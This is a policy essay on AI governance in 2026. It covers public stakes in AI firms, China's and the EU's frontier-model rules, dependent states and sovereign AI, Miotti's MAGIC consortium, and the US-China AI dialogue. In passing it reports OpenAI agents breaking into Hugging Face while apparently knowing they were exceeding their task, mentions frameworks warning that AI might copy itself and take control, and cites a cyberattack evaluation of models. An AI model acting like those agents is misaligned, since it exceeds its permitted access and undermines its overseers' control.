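Administration officials have mostly dismissed the idea that AI's dangers might justify slower progress. Trump called the people asking for a slowdown "negative forces" and said that regulation should not stifle AI. Yet the administration had forced one developer to withdraw two models, delayed another's launch and agreed to talks on AI with China. It appears to accept that particular models can be dangerous but to reject any general rule that might make the country lose its lead.

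### Public shares and public ownership

A separate debate concerned who should own the AI companies. According to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake so that citizens could share in the profits from AI. Senator Sanders wanted the government to own 50% of the large AI companies. The Trump administration had already taken shares in other companies, including the chip-maker Intel.

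Kalash argues that nationalization has already begun, if the word covers government shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. This is close to what others call soft nationalization. He thinks a small public stake could also suit the companies, because it might win them political support while burdening them less than strict regulation or a break-up would.

A 5% stake would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. If the shares carried no votes, the government could not use them to demand a safety test or stop a release, and if they did, the other owners could still outvote it. The stake would be a way to share money, which is a reasonable aim whether or not AI is dangerous. A 50% stake could give the government real influence over safety and everything else the company does.

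The journalist Ackerman (2026) does rely on danger in his case for full public ownership, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He argues that such people should not be in charge, whether they are building something that could end humanity or exaggerating to attract investors. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation.

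The legal route is doubtful. The Act no longer contains a power to requisition property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without permission from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At its November value, Anthropic alone would cost almost $2 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government collects in a year.

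Ackerman also says Anthropic would let AI kill up to 50 people before regulators intervened. This misreads the draft bill, under which an expected harm of 50 deaths or serious injuries would justify blocking a model. Companies would still face lawsuits for smaller harms.

He objects that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but public ownership would give that state the models directly. Unlike Anthropic, which refused to support mass surveillance, a nationalized company could not refuse unless Congress wrote limits into the law that created it.

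Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalization and small public stakes. He argues that officials would choose which companies and methods to support, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter chose to run the agency that regulated airlines. Kahn found the agency so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it.

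Thierer's most original argument is about speech: a government with influence over an AI company could affect what millions of people read when they ask a question. Sacks has similarly warned about AI under central government control. The Trump administration used the same kind of influence over a steel company when it kept an unprofitable plant in Illinois open through its special share in U.S. Steel.

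These are strong objections to public ownership, but they do not show that the companies will be careful enough. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, and he treats licensing as part of the same dangerous trend as nationalization. Someone who accepts his case against ownership could still want an agency that can block a dangerous model, because blocking a release gives officials much less control over the model's answers than ownership would.

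Public ownership could weaken safety rules. If a rule reduced a company's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. Kalash warns that a state which owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it, enforce liability or challenge its market power. A state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without strictly separating those roles.

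He proposes placing any shares in an independent public fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and the company would get no exemption from liability, competition law or safety rules, and no promise of a bailout. These limits would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would remove most of the control that people who fear catastrophe hope to gain from ownership.

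In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, surveyed about 3,000 American adults. Asked to choose between rules and speed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The survey didn't ask who should own the companies, so this result doesn't show support for public ownership. The question also didn't mention China, and the survey took place a year before the break-ins.

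## China, Europe and states without frontier developers, 2017 to 2026

The Chinese government warns about AI escaping human control and has more power over its developers than the American government has over its own, yet American officials have often cited China as a reason to move faster. The European Union regulates frontier models that mostly come from abroad. Most other countries depend on those models and have little say over them, as they discovered when the American export directive of June 2026 cut off their access overnight.

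### China's two aims

The Chinese government published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Officials wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). They also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their advances. Chinese officials were thus using the advantage rationale four years before the American security commission's report.

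The planners promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and aimed to have the first AI laws and a system for assessing safety by 2025. They expected the main concern to be jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and weren't thinking of mass death. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also mean independent of foreign suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that the phrase "self-reliant and controllable" covers both reducing foreign dependence and keeping important systems under government authority.

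Chinese policy addressed loss of control more clearly from September 2024, when a standards committee working under the internet regulator published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A revised version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

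China's binding AI rules mostly address concerns other than catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, who can in practice keep it off the market. This is close to the licensing that Western safety advocates have asked for. But officials look mainly for forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

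Chinese leaders use the slogan "coordinating development and security" to present growth and control as parts of one plan. Neither the slogan nor President Biden's 2024 memorandum specifies how much progress each government would give up if the two aims conflicted.

### How Beijing steers private developers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, and the state has several ways of directing them. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took a board seat. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which pushed them towards Chinese suppliers. The government also blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool created by Chinese developers, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Its current five-year plan provides for model evaluations and public purchases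 of computing services. A 2025 law reaffirmed the state's support for private business.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing is unlikely to nationalize an AI developer, because the government can already make a private company behave like a national asset. A takeover could also drive away researchers and slow the company down. The Cairo Review predicts harsher measures only in exceptional cases, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an indispensable company that resisted guidance. Even then, it predicts that officials would start with tighter licences, control over computing power and compulsory access to models. This is a plausible reading of Chinese policy, but it is an outside inference and cannot establish what leaders would do in an emergency.

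It is also unclear how much Chinese AI developers work with the military. The Cairo Review says there is no sign that they are deeply involved in the country's military industry, but an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces.

The Chinese and American governments each tend to see the other's controls as preparation for conflict. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the US military, while many Americans regard Chinese developers as effectively state-owned. The Review also criticises Anthropic for combining a call for strict safety rules on advanced AI with the claim that the United States must stay decisively ahead. The more convincingly American companies compare AI to a weapon, the more reason Chinese officials have to treat those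 companies as part of a weapons programme. In the race models, this would increase enmity and leave the leader less room to take safety precautions.

### European rules for frontier models

The European Union regulates AI developers without owning them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a large effect on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition covers more than catastrophic risk, but the Act's preamble mentions help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems of human control.

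The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a level that GPT-4 had probably already passed. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Both powers make the Act easier to keep up to date than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

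Providers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It names four risks that companies should always consider: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

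The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a provider, examine its model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers.

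Of the public powers over frontier models covered so far, the Commission's come closest to what the risk rationale requires. The Commission can act on its own evaluation, which the agency in Anthropic's proposed framework might not be allowed to do. It also has published criteria, unlike the American officials who sent the June directive. But the Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the Pentagon dispute. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

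Europe spends public money on computing partly because its regulators cannot make an American company supply a useful model, though they can keep a dangerous one out of Europe. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and said they would let all European scientists and companies, not just the largest firms, develop the most advanced models. She argued for them on grounds of competitiveness and access. The programme is meant to bring more developers to the frontier, though it may also help researchers study safety.

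Europe's planned gigafactories probably won't bring it very close to American computing capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey give figures for the gap in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Europe plans four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each, so together they would have fewer chips than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single American data centre. Europe would have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's.

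### The June directive as seen by dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski use "dependent states" for every country except the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. When the June directive led Anthropic to withdraw its models, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, and usually without a right to compensation. Those that used the models through a large cloud company lost access too, because the order applied to the developer. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

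When American officials began restoring access, they first exempted selected partners, which suggested that governments might have to offer something in return for reliable access. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

Defenders in a dependent state may lose their AI tools while attackers keep theirs. A criminal can use stolen accounts or a model with public weights, but a hospital or power company usually has to follow the rules. A measure meant to prevent cyberattacks could therefore leave an ally less able to stop them. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that this danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software.

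### What a dependent state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think building a national frontier model is unrealistic for almost every country. They expect a single leading model to cost between $1 billion and $3 billion to train by late 2027, excluding data centres and staff.

Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which helps countries willing to stay behind the leaders. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train today. In two years, training an equally capable one would take an eighth of the computing and cost about $38 million at today's prices. If the cost of leading models keeps growing 3.5 times a year, the best model would by then cost about $3.7 billion. A country willing to be two years behind could therefore train a model for about 1% of the cost of the best one.

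Woodward and Rogoyski recommend buying more limited kinds of independence.

| What the state controls | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
| Data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive information |
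| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by the global market |
| Testing teams and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

Britain is roughly following this plan. It is expanding public computing and funding domestic companies, and it can test models unusually well through UK AISI. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain still lost access in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that its remaining problem is diplomatic, because only the US government can promise not to cut it off again.

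They want dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also suggest that producer countries that restrict a model keep supplying it to allied cyber-defence agencies and essential services. This is a sensible compromise when the danger is hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems. It would be a poor response to the risk of losing control of a model, since a model that might escape is no safer when an ally runs it.

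Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep copies of open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off. This is the cheapest protection against losing access, but the same models may also help attackers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested on a simulated 32-step attack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed 17 steps on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 in UK AISI's earlier test, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models, which the testers ran without some of their usual safeguards, averaged 28.5 steps.

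A government worried about losing access can keep using a downloaded open-weight model because nobody can recall it. But criminals can keep copies too, which makes such a model one of the worst outcomes for a government worried about misuse. By late July, American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Such limits would give other countries another reason to store copies or build their own models.

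Satellite navigation followed a similar course. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning that allies will duplicate a technology if they cannot trust its owner. Duplication could do more harm in frontier AI than in satellite navigation, where it mostly wasted money, because another frontier developer could make a race more dangerous.

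Woodward and Rogoyski are less convincing about the Hugging Face attack. They say OpenAI's agents were following their instructions inside a badly sealed environment and had not gone rogue. METR's evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task counts against that view. Woodward and Rogoyski's practical advice still holds under either account. Any organisation, even one without a frontier model, can limit what an agent may access and watch for unusual activity.

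### Does sovereign AI feed an arms race?

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), published in Lawfare, distinguishes two kinds of national control over AI. Under strong sovereignty, all the chips, data, energy and skilled staff come from inside the country, while under weak sovereignty, trusted allies supply some of them. Frazier argues that governments were moving towards the strong version, partly because the Biden administration had sorted countries into three groups with different access to American chips. The Trump administration later dropped that rule, but the directive of 2026 gave countries a new reason to worry.

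Frazier thinks pursuing strong sovereignty would feed an arms race. Only governments and companies close to them can afford the infrastructure, and they justify the expense on national security grounds. Military projects then get most of the money, research becomes secret, and countries cooperate less. Other governments respond with their own programmes, which appears to confirm everyone's original fears.

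The argument is strongest for countries that could compete at the frontier. Kenya would not threaten anyone by running a local-language model in its own data centre, and Frazier accepts that many countries lack the energy or expertise for full independence. About 70% of the national projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Most AI programmes described as sovereign are therefore closer to weak sovereignty.

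As a remedy, Frazier proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5%, into independent funds for health, education and other public uses. This would need no treaty, but a government could raise its military budget to cover the contribution and race as fast as before. He also proposes that countries share AI technology by default and justify any restriction. That would reduce the fear of being cut off, but would also spread dangerous abilities unless the exceptions were broad enough to cover them.

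### One international project

If several national projects would be dangerous, governments could build one together. Belfield's partnership would begin with the United States and its allies. Miotti (2025) proposes a much more restrictive arrangement in *Taking control*, a plan prepared for the British summit of 2023. His Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most powerful AI. Miotti leads ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

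| Size of the training run | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations, at first | Only MAGIC |
| Above a lower "danger threshold" | Companies that convince a certified regulator their model is safe |
| Below the danger threshold | Anyone |

Researchers from all member countries would work at a secure site, mainly on how to control advanced AI. They would build more powerful systems only after finding convincing evidence that they could do so safely. MAGIC could lower the limits as better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

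To check compliance, governments would register large training runs, audit AI facilities, monitor data centres that hold many advanced chips and protect employees who reported violations. Chips might eventually contain monitoring devices. Countries that stayed out could lose access to advanced hardware and face sanctions. Officials would also prepare a "kill switch", a tested procedure for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Miotti suggests practising by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

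Dangerous work by anyone except the international body would itself be proof of a violation, as in the 1946 American proposal for atomic energy.

But the starting threshold is now very low. A developer with 1,000 of the leading chips of 2023 could reach 10^24 operations in about a month, for roughly $1.4 million. Inspectors would find a cluster of that size much harder to detect than a frontier data centre. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and its weights have been public since December 2024, so people around the world already have copies of a model above the limit. A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, but it would allow more dangerous models.

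Miotti acknowledges that experts do not yet know how to prove that such systems are safe. MAGIC would therefore begin as a halt to frontier development combined with a research laboratory, and member governments would probably disagree about when to end the halt. As with the halt that Barnett and Scher prefer, its appeal depends on how likely loss of control seems, and researchers might never find the evidence needed to end it.

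The consortium would also concentrate power, as any single project would. Miotti describes it as democratic oversight, but he does not explain how member states would vote or what would stop a powerful one from taking over the site. Its security rules would conflict with its membership, because a laboratory with staff from rival countries is hard to protect from those countries' spies.

The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to stop racing. Supporters can reply that a treaty would bind both countries, which would address the fear of falling behind if each trusted the inspections. Miotti expected most major AI powers to sign within a year of the 2023 summit, but none has come close.

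### The US-China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". This goal is an easy place to start because terrorists and criminals threaten both countries, and neither government has to accept limits on itself.

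Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month, after Trump and Xi met at the White House, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence". It said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

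China's commerce ministry presented the first session of the US-China AI dialogue as part of wider trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks but said the main channel for governing AI should be the United Nations, where China has more support than it would in a group led by Washington. The Chinese account leaves more room for other countries than the American one, which makes the dialogue sound like an arrangement between two superpowers.

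In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help each government to understand the other's safety claims, but not to verify them.

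The incident channel could be more useful. If American agents broke into a Chinese company by accident, as they broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, even if the two governments were still racing each other. But to give it, a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, possibly before it understood what had happened.

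Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither leader announced binding limits, so Xi's statement doesn't show that China would accept them.

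On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Companies from the five countries now need Washington's permission to import chips that American companies can bring in without it.

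The Cairo Review predicted in the summer that the dialogue would help manage crises but have little effect on the competition for frontier AI. That looks right so far. UDN reported that the governments planned another session for 27 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December, with the dispute over chips still unresolved.
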